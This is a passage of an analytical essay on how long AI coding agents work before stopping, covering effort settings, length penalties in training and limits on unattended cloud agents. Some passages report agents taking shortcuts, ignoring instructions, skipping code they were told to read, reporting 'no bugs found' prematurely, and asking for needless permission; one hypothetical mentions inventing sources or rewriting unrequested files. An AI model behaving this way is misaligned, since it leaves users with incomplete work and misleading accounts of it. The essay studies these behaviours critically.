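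Dean and Boddy's other profiles lead to quite different answers. If a job produces its whole $60 when it finishes, removing the wait changes which jobs are worth starting, but doesn't make that job longer. With a waiting user, the job has to take less than 37.5 minutes to be worth its cost, while an unattended agent could spend up to 10 hours on it. Many bug fixes are probably closer to this case than to the report, since half a fix may be useless. Runs would then get longer mainly because people hand over bigger jobs.

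If the value rises by $1 a minute with no upper limit, an agent with a waiting user shouldn't start, and an unattended agent should never stop. The conclusion that runs stay finite therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as a price for computing. Most ordinary tasks have diminishing returns, because there is a limit to how useful a bug fix or a market report can be. An open-ended goal such as making more money might not have them, at least for a long time.

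### Limits of the model

The assumption that every minute of waiting costs the same is unrealistic. Suppose the user watches for five minutes and then turns to other work, losing nothing more. Waiting then costs $7.50 however much longer the run lasts, and the best stopping time goes back up to 41 minutes. A user limits an agent's effort only while they are unable or unwilling to do something else, which is why runs beyond the semi-async valley can be so long.

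Delay can still do harm when the user walks away. In the intensive-care example, the harm comes from treating the patient late, and it would be just as great if the doctor spent the wait on another patient. The programmer who needs a fix before a meeting has a milder version of the same problem.

A real agent also may not calculate any of this. The programs that Horvitz and colleagues studied had explicit estimates of how much their answers would improve and how much harm delay would do. A language model usually has neither estimate, and it may misjudge how good its work is. It might also be a satisficer, which stops once its work is good enough. With a standard of 80% quality, it would finish the first report in 16 minutes whether or not a user was waiting. The model shows when an agent should stop if its designers want the best balance between quality and the drawbacks of working longer,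 but an actual agent may stop earlier or later.

Finally, the model covers only effort: the agent chooses when to stop, and more time always improves the result. The equations therefore do not distinguish an agent that spends the extra 28 minutes checking its facts from one that spends them rewriting files nobody had mentioned or inventing sources for the report.

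## Have companies cut agents' effort to spare users the wait?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that they made their models think less because users disliked the wait. Anthropic did it in Claude Code in March 2026 and reversed the change five weeks later. OpenAI has shortened ChatGPT's default thinking several times since September 2025, and it stopped sending free users' harder questions to its slower models automatically. Each of these changes also saved computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the companies were motivated by users' impatience.

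### What the effort setting controls

Claude Code has a reasoning effort setting with levels from low to max. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the setting controls how much work the agent does as well as how long it thinks. At higher levels, the agent reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. At lower levels, it tends to ask the user for missing information instead of using tokens to find it.

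The software sends the chosen level to the model with each request, and the model has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. In Anthropic's illustration, the same request takes about seven times as many tokens at high effort. The setting doesn't fix the amount of work, though. If the agent plans to investigate three possible causes of a bug and the first is right, it can skip the other two at any level.

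Anthropic describes the default effort setting as the level at which the model uses as many resources on a task as most people would want. The company therefore has to guess how much time and money its users are willing to give up, and that guess determines how hard the agent works for everyone who doesn't change the setting.

### Five weeks at medium effort

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. According to its April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. They also used a disproportionate number of tokens.

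In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced latency on most tasks. It also avoided occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more before reaching their usage limits. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default, calling it "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" in its release note. The release also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that gives the user high effort for one turn.

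Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible selector to remind people they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. In April Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the medium default on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He said medium effort was a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users and pointed out that a dialog had let them opt out. He also promised to test high effort as the default for business customers.

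On 7 April Anthropic restored the higher default for everyone, and its postmortem calls the March change "the wrong tradeoff". Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with a default of xhigh, one level above high. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends xhigh for most coding work, and low or medium for tightly scoped jobs or those sensitive to cost or latency. The higher default lasted, but defaults did not keep rising. A third-party guide from July, claudefa.st's *Model vs effort*, lists high as the default for every model with the setting except Opus 4.7.

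People tend to leave defaults alone, so the users who stayed on medium don't show that most programmers preferred the faster agent. One person who replied to Cherny did not know about the change until the quality of the work collapsed, and lost perhaps a day fixing it. Another guessed that most people use Claude Code to fix the visible parts of websites and would prefer lower latency to better results on very hard problems. Anthropic hasn't said how many users turned the effort back down after 7 April, which would help show which kind of user was more typical.

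An impatient user might choose to have an agent put in more effort, because a quick run followed by an hour of repairs can take more time overall than a longer run that needs no repairs.

### Other causes of the complaints

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports her finding that Claude used to read several files before it changed anything, but began to edit much sooner between late February and early March. She also found that it stopped too early, avoided responsibility and asked for unnecessary permission.

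Some of Laurenzo's findings closely resemble Anthropic's description of low effort, but the timing doesn't fit well. Laurenzo dated a fall of about 67% in the depth of Claude's thinking to late February, before medium effort became the default in March. Cherny replied that Anthropic had started to leave the thinking out of the transcripts on users' computers, so an analysis of those files would find less of it than the model had produced. He also mentioned a change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began adjusting how long it thought instead of working within a fixed budget. The audit is decent evidence that a heavy user's agent was doing less preparation, but it can't show how much the March change contributed.

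Two later changes made things worse. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After that long, the conversation had dropped out of the cache, a store that makes repeated requests cheaper and faster, so shortening it would make it quicker and cheaper to reload. The clearing was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent kept working with less and less memory of its reasons for what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

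The postmortem's summary gives latency as the reason for this change, while its detailed account gives the user's cost. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to save its own money and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Saving time for a user who has been away for an hour is an odd priority, although they would certainly notice a delay when they returned.

The last change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it on 16 April, together with Opus 4.7, with the stated aim of reducing verbosity. Opus 4.7 writes a lot, which makes it better at hard problems but produces more tokens. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and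 Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Shorter text does arrive sooner, but Anthropic didn't present the word limit as a way to reduce waiting, so it's at best an indirect example of a company cutting effort to spare users the wait. The drop does suggest that limiting what a model writes can also limit its reasoning. Text written between tool calls becomes part of the model's input at the next step, so a 25-word cap may have deprived it of useful notes. Anthropic does not explain the drop, and 3% on one evaluation is a small effect.

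### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that examined each question and sent it to either a fast model or a reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which can take minutes. The router was meant to choose for ChatGPT users, many of whom did not know that different models existed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 router greatly increased the amount of reasoning. The use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI soon let people override the router, though Altman expected most people to stay on Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

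On 11 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain the change as a way to "maximize choice". According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day because reasoning models took so long. OpenAI told WIRED only that, according to user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience.

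The claim that waiting drove people away therefore rests on one anonymous source, and OpenAI has not published the usage figures. The claim is plausible, since long waits on compar:IA also made people slightly less likely to continue a conversation. But a company wouldn't abandon a feature after only four months over an effect that small unless it cared a great deal about daily use.

Cost is the obvious alternative explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change purely as a way to save money, and a sevenfold rise in reasoning among free users must have been expensive. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers at the time, which fits a concern about cost, though paying users may also be more willing to wait for a good answer.

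In August 2026 OpenAI announced that free users would get unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. In September it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro users as well, without giving a reason. Users could still request slow reasoning easily, but OpenAI no longer chose it for them.

### Shorter thinking for people who had chosen it

OpenAI has been more open about cutting thinking time for users who had already selected a reasoning model. On 17 September 2025 it introduced a control for how long GPT-5 thinks. The new default, Standard, was shorter than the previous default for Plus users, which OpenAI kept as Extended. The company said users had told it that answers "can take longer than you'd like".

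OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record further cuts. On 10 January 2026, the company lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users "prefer faster responses". It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. On 3 February it made another small reduction to Standard, based on testing. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts its default thinking times as experiments show where users find the best balance between quality and speed.

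These cases are better evidence than the router because OpenAI itself states the motive, and the people affected had already chosen a slower model. But OpenAI doesn't report how large the cuts were or how it measured preference. The measure matters because waiting affected follow-up questions but not votes in the compar:IA study. Thinking time is also only one part of an agent's effort, and most of these ChatGPT users were waiting for a single answer, not for an agent to read a codebase and run its tests.

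### Buttons, sliders and early answers

ChatGPT's "Answer now" button lets users stop the model's reasoning and get a response at once. The Decoder argues that the button makes sense only as a way to improve engagement figures, and that anyone who wants a good answer should not use it.

That seems too strict. In *Add a Quick Reply button for reasoning models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user asked for a feature they already used in Google's product, because many messages in a long chat need only a reply such as "Got it". More reasoning would hardly improve such replies.

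Pressing such a button is the clearest example of impatience limiting effort, since the model would otherwise have kept thinking. There is no count of how often people press it. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's sample of Claude Code interruptions, 17% of which were because the work was slow, hanging or excessive.

Other controls apply before the work starts, and users can turn many of them up as well as down. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for how much thinking ChatGPT does for a response. In June it had removed Light, its shortest thinking level, although users who wanted a faster answer could still choose Instant. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) lists a setting from September that caps the effort level in Claude Code. Such a cap can limit spending as well as waiting time.

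OpenAI has also made waiting less unpleasant without reducing the work. Since November 2025, users have been able to add details to a long-running query, such as the width of the wall for a new bookshelf, without starting again. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings as they come in.

### Impatience or cost

Lower effort saves both time and money, so a company may choose it to shorten the user's wait, to make the user's allowance last longer or to reduce its own bill. Anthropic's help page on effort levels says that higher levels take longer and make users reach their limits sooner. Cherny cited both latency and cost on Hacker News, and according to Nolan, he said the March change was a response to users who thought Claude used too many tokens.

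Nolan gives more weight to Anthropic's own costs. Demand for Claude had soared, and Anthropic had suffered outages, tightened its limits at peak hours, and announced fewer large data-centre deals than some of its rivals. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company makes its models worse to serve demand, but InfoQ reports that the company told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

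A shortage of computing power can't easily explain why Anthropic returned to high effort after five weeks and then chose an even higher default for its next model. It may have obtained more capacity in the meantime, or decided that angry customers were the bigger risk. Either way, neither the shortage nor the complaints about slowness were enough to keep the default at medium.

GPT-6's early answers are a cleaner test of whether impatience matters, because they nearly separate saving time from saving computing power. The model still does its thinking, but the user sees part of the answer sooner. Since this saves OpenAI little computing power, the company must care about the wait itself. That makes its explanation for the January cuts more believable, although it doesn't show how much of those cuts the wait accounts for.

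Anthropic's advice points the same way, but less clearly. Its help page describes high as the best overall balance of quality and speed, and xhigh as the level for long-running coding and agentic tasks. Anthropic may give this advice because it expects users to walk away from long tasks, or simply because it considers those tasks harder.

Professional coders may have reacted so differently from free ChatGPT users because they had more to lose. A careless edit to a large codebase can take a day to undo, while a mediocre answer to a casual question does little harm. In the previous section's report-writing example, with the first quality curve, a perfect report worth $60 justified a run of about 13 minutes. If the report were worth $600 and the waiting cost stayed the same, the best stopping time would be about 36 minutes. People who dislike waiting equally can therefore want very different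 amounts of effort, and impatience probably restrains agents most on small tasks.

### No clear effect on scope or means

The changes at both companies were about effort. Anthropic tells users that signs of too little effort include skipping a file, not running tests and abandoning a reorganisation of code halfway. An agent can do all of these without going beyond the request or cheating to reach the goal.

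Some developers also complained that Claude ignored instructions and took inappropriate shortcuts, which would be failures of restraint in scope or means. But the lower effort default may not have caused these problems, because it overlapped with the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, and at least one critic wasn't using it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude was sloppy, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes even though he had set the effort to max. Neither Anthropic's postmortem nor OpenAI's release notes report whether unrequested changes or cheating became more or less common after the cuts.

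The programmers who replied to Cherny described agents putting in too little effort and agents putting in too much. One had written a script that interrupts unsupervised agents whenever their reasoning mentions a "pragmatic" fix, because in their experience such fixes were always wrong. Another got tired of a failing test and asked Claude to delete it, then came back a few minutes later to find the agent still trying to repair it.

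## Are time limits trained into the models?

Time limits are partly trained into the models. Several developers reward their models for finishing in fewer steps or less time, and some of the resulting brevity remains after the limit is removed. But the habit is not rigid. Models trained to be brief still work longer on hard problems, some time limits let an agent do more work rather than less, and at least one developer already trains against excessive brevity.

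### Imposed limits and learned habits

A stop button and a token cap, which cuts off reasoning at a fixed length, both act on a model that has already been trained. *Settle* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to stop reasoning, notes that a cap shortens the reasoning without changing the model. If the operator lifts the cap, the model works for as long as it would have without one.

Training can build a limit into a model's behavior. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers taught a model to end its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. In one version, they trained it only on the marker that closes the reasoning, to teach it when to stop without training it on the reasoning itself. They began with 20,000 tokens, saw benchmark scores fall, and chose 30,000 for the final model. Such a model may still stop near 30,000 tokens even if an operator later allows 60,000.

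Effort settings like Claude Code's combine an imposed level with a learned response to it.

An operator can remove the time limits imposed on a background agent, but the agent keeps the habits it learned in training, even when it runs overnight on a cloud machine.

### What an agent learns from running out of time

Agents acquire such habits mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. Developers usually generate several attempts at the same task and compare each reward with the group's average. To end attempts that aren't making progress, they also set an episode limit, which caps the tokens or steps, or a timeout, which caps the clock time.

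What the model learns depends on how the developer scores an attempt that hits the limit. If the attempt counts as a failure, the model learns to finish in time. *DLER* (2025) describes this kind of cutoff as the simplest length penalty and finds that it works well if the rest of the training is sound. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a harsher method, ThinkPrune, which tightens the cutoff step by step.

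If the developer discards overlong attempts instead, exceeding the limit has no consequences. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, cites a study in which discarding them made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts in its own small tests and kept them.

Training software can also favour short tasks by accident. *Forge*, the Chinese AI company MiniMax's account of its training system, describes attempts that last from seconds to hours. If the software trains on whichever attempts finish first, short and easy tasks dominate early training. MiniMax therefore restricts the software to attempts near the front of the queue, for example the first 30%, so it has to wait for the slow ones.

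### SWE-grep's four rounds

Cognition's code-search model SWE-grep, the one with the five-second flow window, had a tight limit throughout training. Pan and colleagues had noticed that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. An ordinary agent may search in 10 to 20 successive rounds, each adding network and tool delays. SWE-grep gets at most four rounds, all within a single user request, though Cognition calls each round a turn. It can make up to eight tool calls at once in each of the first three rounds, and it answers in the fourth.

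The cap limits the number of rounds much more than the number of searches. Raising the parallel searches per round from four to eight let the developers cut the rounds from six to four with no loss of quality. The faster agent could still run at least as many searches as the slower one.

The reward measured only the quality of the answer, a list of files and line ranges. It combined precision, the share of the returned material that is relevant, with recall, the share of the relevant material that the model returns. Cognition gives precision more weight, because irrelevant code distracts the main agent more than a missing file does. With precision P and recall R, the score is

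F = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

Suppose ten files are relevant. An answer that lists eight of them and nothing else scores 0.95, while one that lists all ten plus ten irrelevant files scores 0.56. The reward therefore favours short answers but does not penalise searching. During training, SWE-grep learned to make more tool calls, although Cognition had not explicitly rewarded this.

Small models quickly reached the maximum number of parallel calls, partly by duplicating them, whether or not the extra calls helped. Pan and colleagues then changed how much each attempt counted in training, so that a model would first learn to use a few calls well.

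It's unclear what SWE-grep would do with ten rounds. It might still answer in the fourth because of its training, or it might search until the software stopped it. The published comparison gave every model the same four rounds, and Cognition lists more variable lengths as future work.

### Composer 2's length penalty

Cursor took a different approach with Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026. SWE-grep could search for free until it reached its cap, but every additional bit of effort costs Composer 2 some of its reward. Length penalties were not new, and the *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) had already described one in January 2025. Cursor's has an unusual shape. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives it as

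C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q)).

Here x is the effort in one attempt, a weighted sum of the number of tool calls, the number of rounds, the tokens that tools return, and the tokens the model writes in its thinking, tool calls and final message. The constants k and q determine the shape of the penalty curve. Cursor doesn't give their values or the weights in x, so any worked example has to assume them.

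The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the added penalty per unit of extra effort. If q is 0, the penalty is a straight line, and any q above 0 gives the flattening curve that Cursor describes. With k = 1, for example, the slope is 4^(−q) for a short attempt with x = 3 and 100^(−q) for a long one with x = 99.

| q | Penalty for the short attempt | Penalty for the long attempt | Slope at the end of the short attempt | Slope at the end of the long attempt |
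|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

The long attempt takes 33 times as much effort as the short one, but with q = 0.5 its penalty is only nine times as large. Ten more units of effort would add about 3.5 to the short attempt's penalty and about 1 to the long one's. With q = 2, the penalty cannot exceed 1, and continuing a long attempt adds almost nothing to it.

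Cursor says it chose the curve because people notice extra effort more on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. A similar curve would describe how much waiting burdened the user mentioned earlier, who turned to other work after five minutes.

The formula doesn't account for difficulty, however. The penalty added by each further unit of effort depends only on how much effort the agent has already used, and it shrinks as that amount grows. An agent that wastes 99 units on a trivial bug still gets a larger total penalty than one that fixes it in three, but after 99 units it has little reason to stop. So the penalty discourages small excesses much more than it discourages the very long runs that matter most when nobody is watching.

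Cursor also skipped a common step that would have made the length penalty much harsher. Many training methods divide each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose two attempts both succeed and earn 0.98 and 0.96 after the length penalty. Each is only 0.01 from the average, but the standard deviation is also 0.01, so dividing by it puts each a full point from the average. A success and a failure, with rewards of 1 and 0, would also each end up a full point away. The model would then learn as much from a trivial difference in length as from the difference between working and broken code.

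Composer 2 learned some efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once. Cursor addresses scope separately. For example, one of its tests checks whether the agent leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question.

### Summaries that let the work continue

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A long job eventually fills the window with old code, tool results and reasoning, which can end the run whether or not anyone is waiting for the result. Composer 2 learned to summarize its own work and continue from the summary.

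One training attempt can consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary drops the name of the file that contains the bug, the attempt will probably fail, and training makes similar summaries less likely. On hard problems, Composer 2 often summarizes several times. Cursor found that summaries trained this way consistently caused fewer errors than summaries requested with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

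The same process trained Composer 2 to work quickly on easy tasks and to keep working on hard ones, so it would be misleading to call such a model simply patient or impatient.

### Less waiting, more work

Parallel agents can shorten the wait without reducing the work. Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as a main agent that divides a job among subagents. Moonshot limited training attempts by their "critical steps", according to the model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). This measure counts only the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage of a job.

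Suppose the main agent takes one step to start four subagents, which need 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 61 steps, but only 31 are critical. If the main agent splits the longest job into three jobs of 10 steps each, the total stays at 61 and the critical steps fall to 13. Adding fifty more subagents with 12 steps each would then raise the total to 661 but leave the critical steps at 13.

A limit on critical steps therefore restricts the waiting time but not the total work. The report is right that needless subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but the measure also doesn't penalize them as long as they finish before the slowest subtask.

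At first Moonshot also rewarded the main agent for creating subagents, because it tended to do everything itself. An agent can earn that reward by starting dozens of subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot added another reward for subtasks that subagents complete. It reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training. A review, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), cautions that Moonshot hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to reproduce the method.

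On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the group of agents reached the same quality levels 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its best score was higher (79.0% versus 72.7%). The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

Running more agents doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared the number of subagents that different models ran at once with the time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Perhaps K2.5 continued to start subagents after the training bonus for doing so was removed, though comparing two models isn't enough to establish that.

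MiniMax rewards speed more directly. Its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, earned part of its reward for how quickly it completed a task relative to a reference point, presumably other attempts. Completion time includes the time that tools and subagents take. As with critical steps, the agent can earn this reward by doing the same work in parallel or by doing less of it.

### When the budget grows

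Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* report makes the most direct statement that brevity learned in training can persist. It describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets often can't use a larger one and cut their reasoning short even when a complex problem needs more. The report gives no figures for this.

Moonshot regards this as a defect and designed a training method called Toggle to prevent it. Training alternates between two phases. In one phase, on problems the model already solves reliably, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within a token budget. Moonshot derives the budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In the other phase, the model can use the full token allowance and only correctness counts.

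When Moonshot applied Toggle to an earlier model, K2 Thinking, output fell by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in performance. The model repeated fewer checks and did fewer mechanical calculations. Moonshot trained it with a budget only on mathematics and programming, but its answers to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested what happens when a model trained to be brief is allowed more tokens. He had Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, attempt each training problem four times with at most 8,000 tokens. He then trained it mainly on the two shortest correct attempts, and repeated the process once. Like a length penalty, this method favours short successes over long ones.

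On 8,983 new problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the resulting brief model used about a third fewer tokens than the original and was about as accurate (82.0% correct compared with 82.2%). Lorup then let every attempt that had hit the limit continue to 80,000 tokens. On the 1,276 hardest problems, the original model gained 32 correct answers and the brief model gained 11. The brief model finished 25 correct answers behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 49. Fifteen of those 25 were among the 279 problems from mathematics competitions.

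So the training did small but lasting harm that the 32,000-token test had hidden. The brief model also hadn't learned to stay under 8,000 tokens. On competition problems it used an average of 21,400 tokens, far more than in any of the short attempts it had trained on, and 70 of its 279 attempts ran into the 32,000-token limit. With more room, about 12% of its interrupted attempts on the hard problems turned into additional correct answers, nearly matching the original model's 15%. It fell behind the original mainly because it stopped on its own more often.

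DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did nearly the opposite when it trained Speciale, a variant of its V3.2 model, with a weaker length penalty. DeepSeek (2025) describes the standard model as a balance between reasoning and length, and says Speciale is stronger on complex tasks but uses more tokens. Speciale was also trained on different data, including more mathematical proofs, so the weaker penalty may not explain all of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the standard penalty had prevented some useful work.

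These tests use questions with a single correct answer. An agent that spends hours on a codebase might behave differently. A good test would be to give SWE-grep or Composer 2 the same tasks with a much larger allowance.

### Satisficers, or maximizers on a budget

A model that has learned to be brief may stop once its answer is good enough, or it may still aim for the best answer possible and would use a larger budget if it had one.

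Lorup's model fits the first description fairly well. He interrupted its reasoning every 2,048 tokens and asked for an answer, to find the point where the answer stopped changing. In the original model, 54% of the thinking on the hardest problems came after that point. Of the thinking that training removed, 86% had come after it, so the model had mostly learned to stop going over finished work.

SWE-grep looks more like a system that maximizes answer quality within a fixed limit. Its searches increased during training because they improved the answer, and only the cap limited them. The small models that filled their allowance with duplicate searches gained nothing from them.

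Composer 2 probably falls in between. Tests either pass or fail, so polishing code that already passes doesn't raise the reward. But an agent can't be certain its code will pass, and another check may slightly raise the chance, like another coat of paint in the car-painting example. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and the deduction is a hundredth of C(x), with k = 1 and q = 0.5. After three units of effort, one more unit of checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. After 99 units, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Without the penalty, any increase in the chance of passing would make another check worthwhile.

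The model is like Simon's house seller, who counts the cost of waiting, except that the model's penalty for waiting comes from training. It has learned to limit its effort as if a user were waiting, and it continues to do so when no one is. If this is right, moving an agent to the cloud won't by itself make it work much longer, whereas an agent that responded to the actual effects of delay probably would.

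I wouldn't rely on that habit for long-term restraint, though. It is weakest on long runs, where the penalty is flattest. Developers can also change the penalty in the next model, and Moonshot already alternates it with training that encourages long reasoning. They can also make models spend more effort by default. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, offers low, high and max effort and defaults to max, according to its documentation.

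### Saving time or saving tokens

Whether developers will keep these penalties when users are no longer waiting for a response depends partly on why they introduced them. Some cite latency, some cite the cost of tokens, and some cite both.

| Model | What the training limits or rewards | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-grep | Number of search rounds | Latency |
| Kimi K2.5, parallel agents | Critical steps | Latency |
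| MiniMax M2.5 | Completion time | User experience and deadlines |
| Kimi K2.5, Toggle | Tokens | Token efficiency |
| Composer 2 | Tokens, tool calls and rounds | Time and resources |

Moonshot's Kimi has separate limits for latency and computing power. Moonshot describes critical steps as a "latency-oriented metric", while the technical report justifies token budgets by the computing power they save. A swarm of subagents can stay within the limit on critical steps while using a huge number of tokens. MiniMax argues that completion time is central to the user's experience, and says in its announcement of M2.5 that the real world is full of deadlines.

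Cursor's motives are harder to separate, because its report introduces the length penalty as part of a good experience for developers, which depends on both the time and the resources that an answer takes. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, likewise presents the model's balance of accuracy and cost as suited to interactive work. But the penalty doesn't measure time. A test suite that runs for an hour and prints one line adds almost nothing to x, while a long message that the model writes in seconds adds much more. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell how closely x follows the time a user waits.

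Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published comparable formulas for their coding agents, so the reason for any length penalty in the most widely used products is unknown.

A company that penalizes token use in training to save computing power has the same reason to do so when the user is asleep. It could more easily stop rewarding fast completion, although an overnight job may still have to finish by morning.

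## What stops an agent when nobody is waiting?

Even when nobody is waiting for an agent, it stops by default when the model judges the task done, often too early. A run can also end because the agent asks a question, needs permission to act, fills its context window, spends its budget or is still running when its cloud machine shuts down. If none of these stops the agent, somebody still has to review the result.

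### Clocks and budgets

The simplest limit is how long the cloud machine can run. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session lasts at most 59 minutes, and no setting can extend it. GitHub advises users to split longer jobs into smaller ones. Mistral, a French company, lets its cloud coding agent run for up to 24 hours, according to its help page *Limits and lifecycle*. Anthropic counts cloud sessions toward the same allowance as a subscriber's other work with Claude.

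| Cloud agent | Limits on time | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | 59 minutes per session | One pull request per task; AI credits and server minutes |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web | 24 hours per session; 3 hours without a reply from the user | 100 sessions a day for paying users, 2 for free users |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | An unanswered question can wait until the cloud environment expires | The subscriber's usage limits |

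GitHub gives no reason for the 59 minutes. For agent jobs that start automatically, GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* gives a default limit of 20 minutes and a maximum of six hours. It recommends higher limits for projects that take longer to build and test, so the limit depends on the speed of the project's tools rather than on how long users are willing to wait.

Budgets work differently because they replace a watching user who could stop an agent from spending too much. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a cap on what an agent can spend in one session, especially for automation "where no one is actively monitoring the agent's work" (*Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, 2026). When an interactive session reaches the cap, the software prompts the user to decide whether to raise it, and the agent can then continue where it left off. An unattended run ends. In either case, a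 response already under way finishes first, so spending can go slightly over the cap.

Osmani warns that without such a cap, an agent can use up a week's budget in an afternoon. But a cap is a crude substitute for the stopping rule in the earlier report-writing example, because it ends the run at a fixed amount of spending, whether or not the next minute of work would have been worth the money.

### A full context window

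When the context window fills, an agent can keep going by summarizing its earlier work, as Composer 2 does. Programmers call this compaction. OpenAI describes Codex compacting repeatedly during a long task, and Anthropic's cloud sessions start compacting before the window is full. A full window now ends a run mainly when compaction can't shrink the conversation enough.

Each summary can lose something, though, including the purpose of the work. Osmani describes goals that lose detail as the agent repeatedly summarizes them. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent can store its goal as a separate record, so the goal doesn't depend on what remains of the conversation. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) addresses the problem by inserting reminders when the agent needs them.

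An agent can also keep running because it has lost track of its goal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains of endless rounds of subagents and tests that don't bring the visible result any closer. This is one person's report, but a user watching the run would probably have stopped it.

### Stopping with time to spare

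Several teams that let agents run for hours or days found that the agents gave up early. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes experiments at Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked on one project for weeks. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much better at long independent work.

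The security firm Trail of Bits had a similar problem when it used Codex to look for bugs in widely used open-source software. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when engineers asked it to read everything. The engineers built a tool that records which lines Codex has read. More than once, Codex reported "no bugs found". That could be the right answer for heavily audited code, but the engineers treated it as an intermediate result and told Codex to keep looking.

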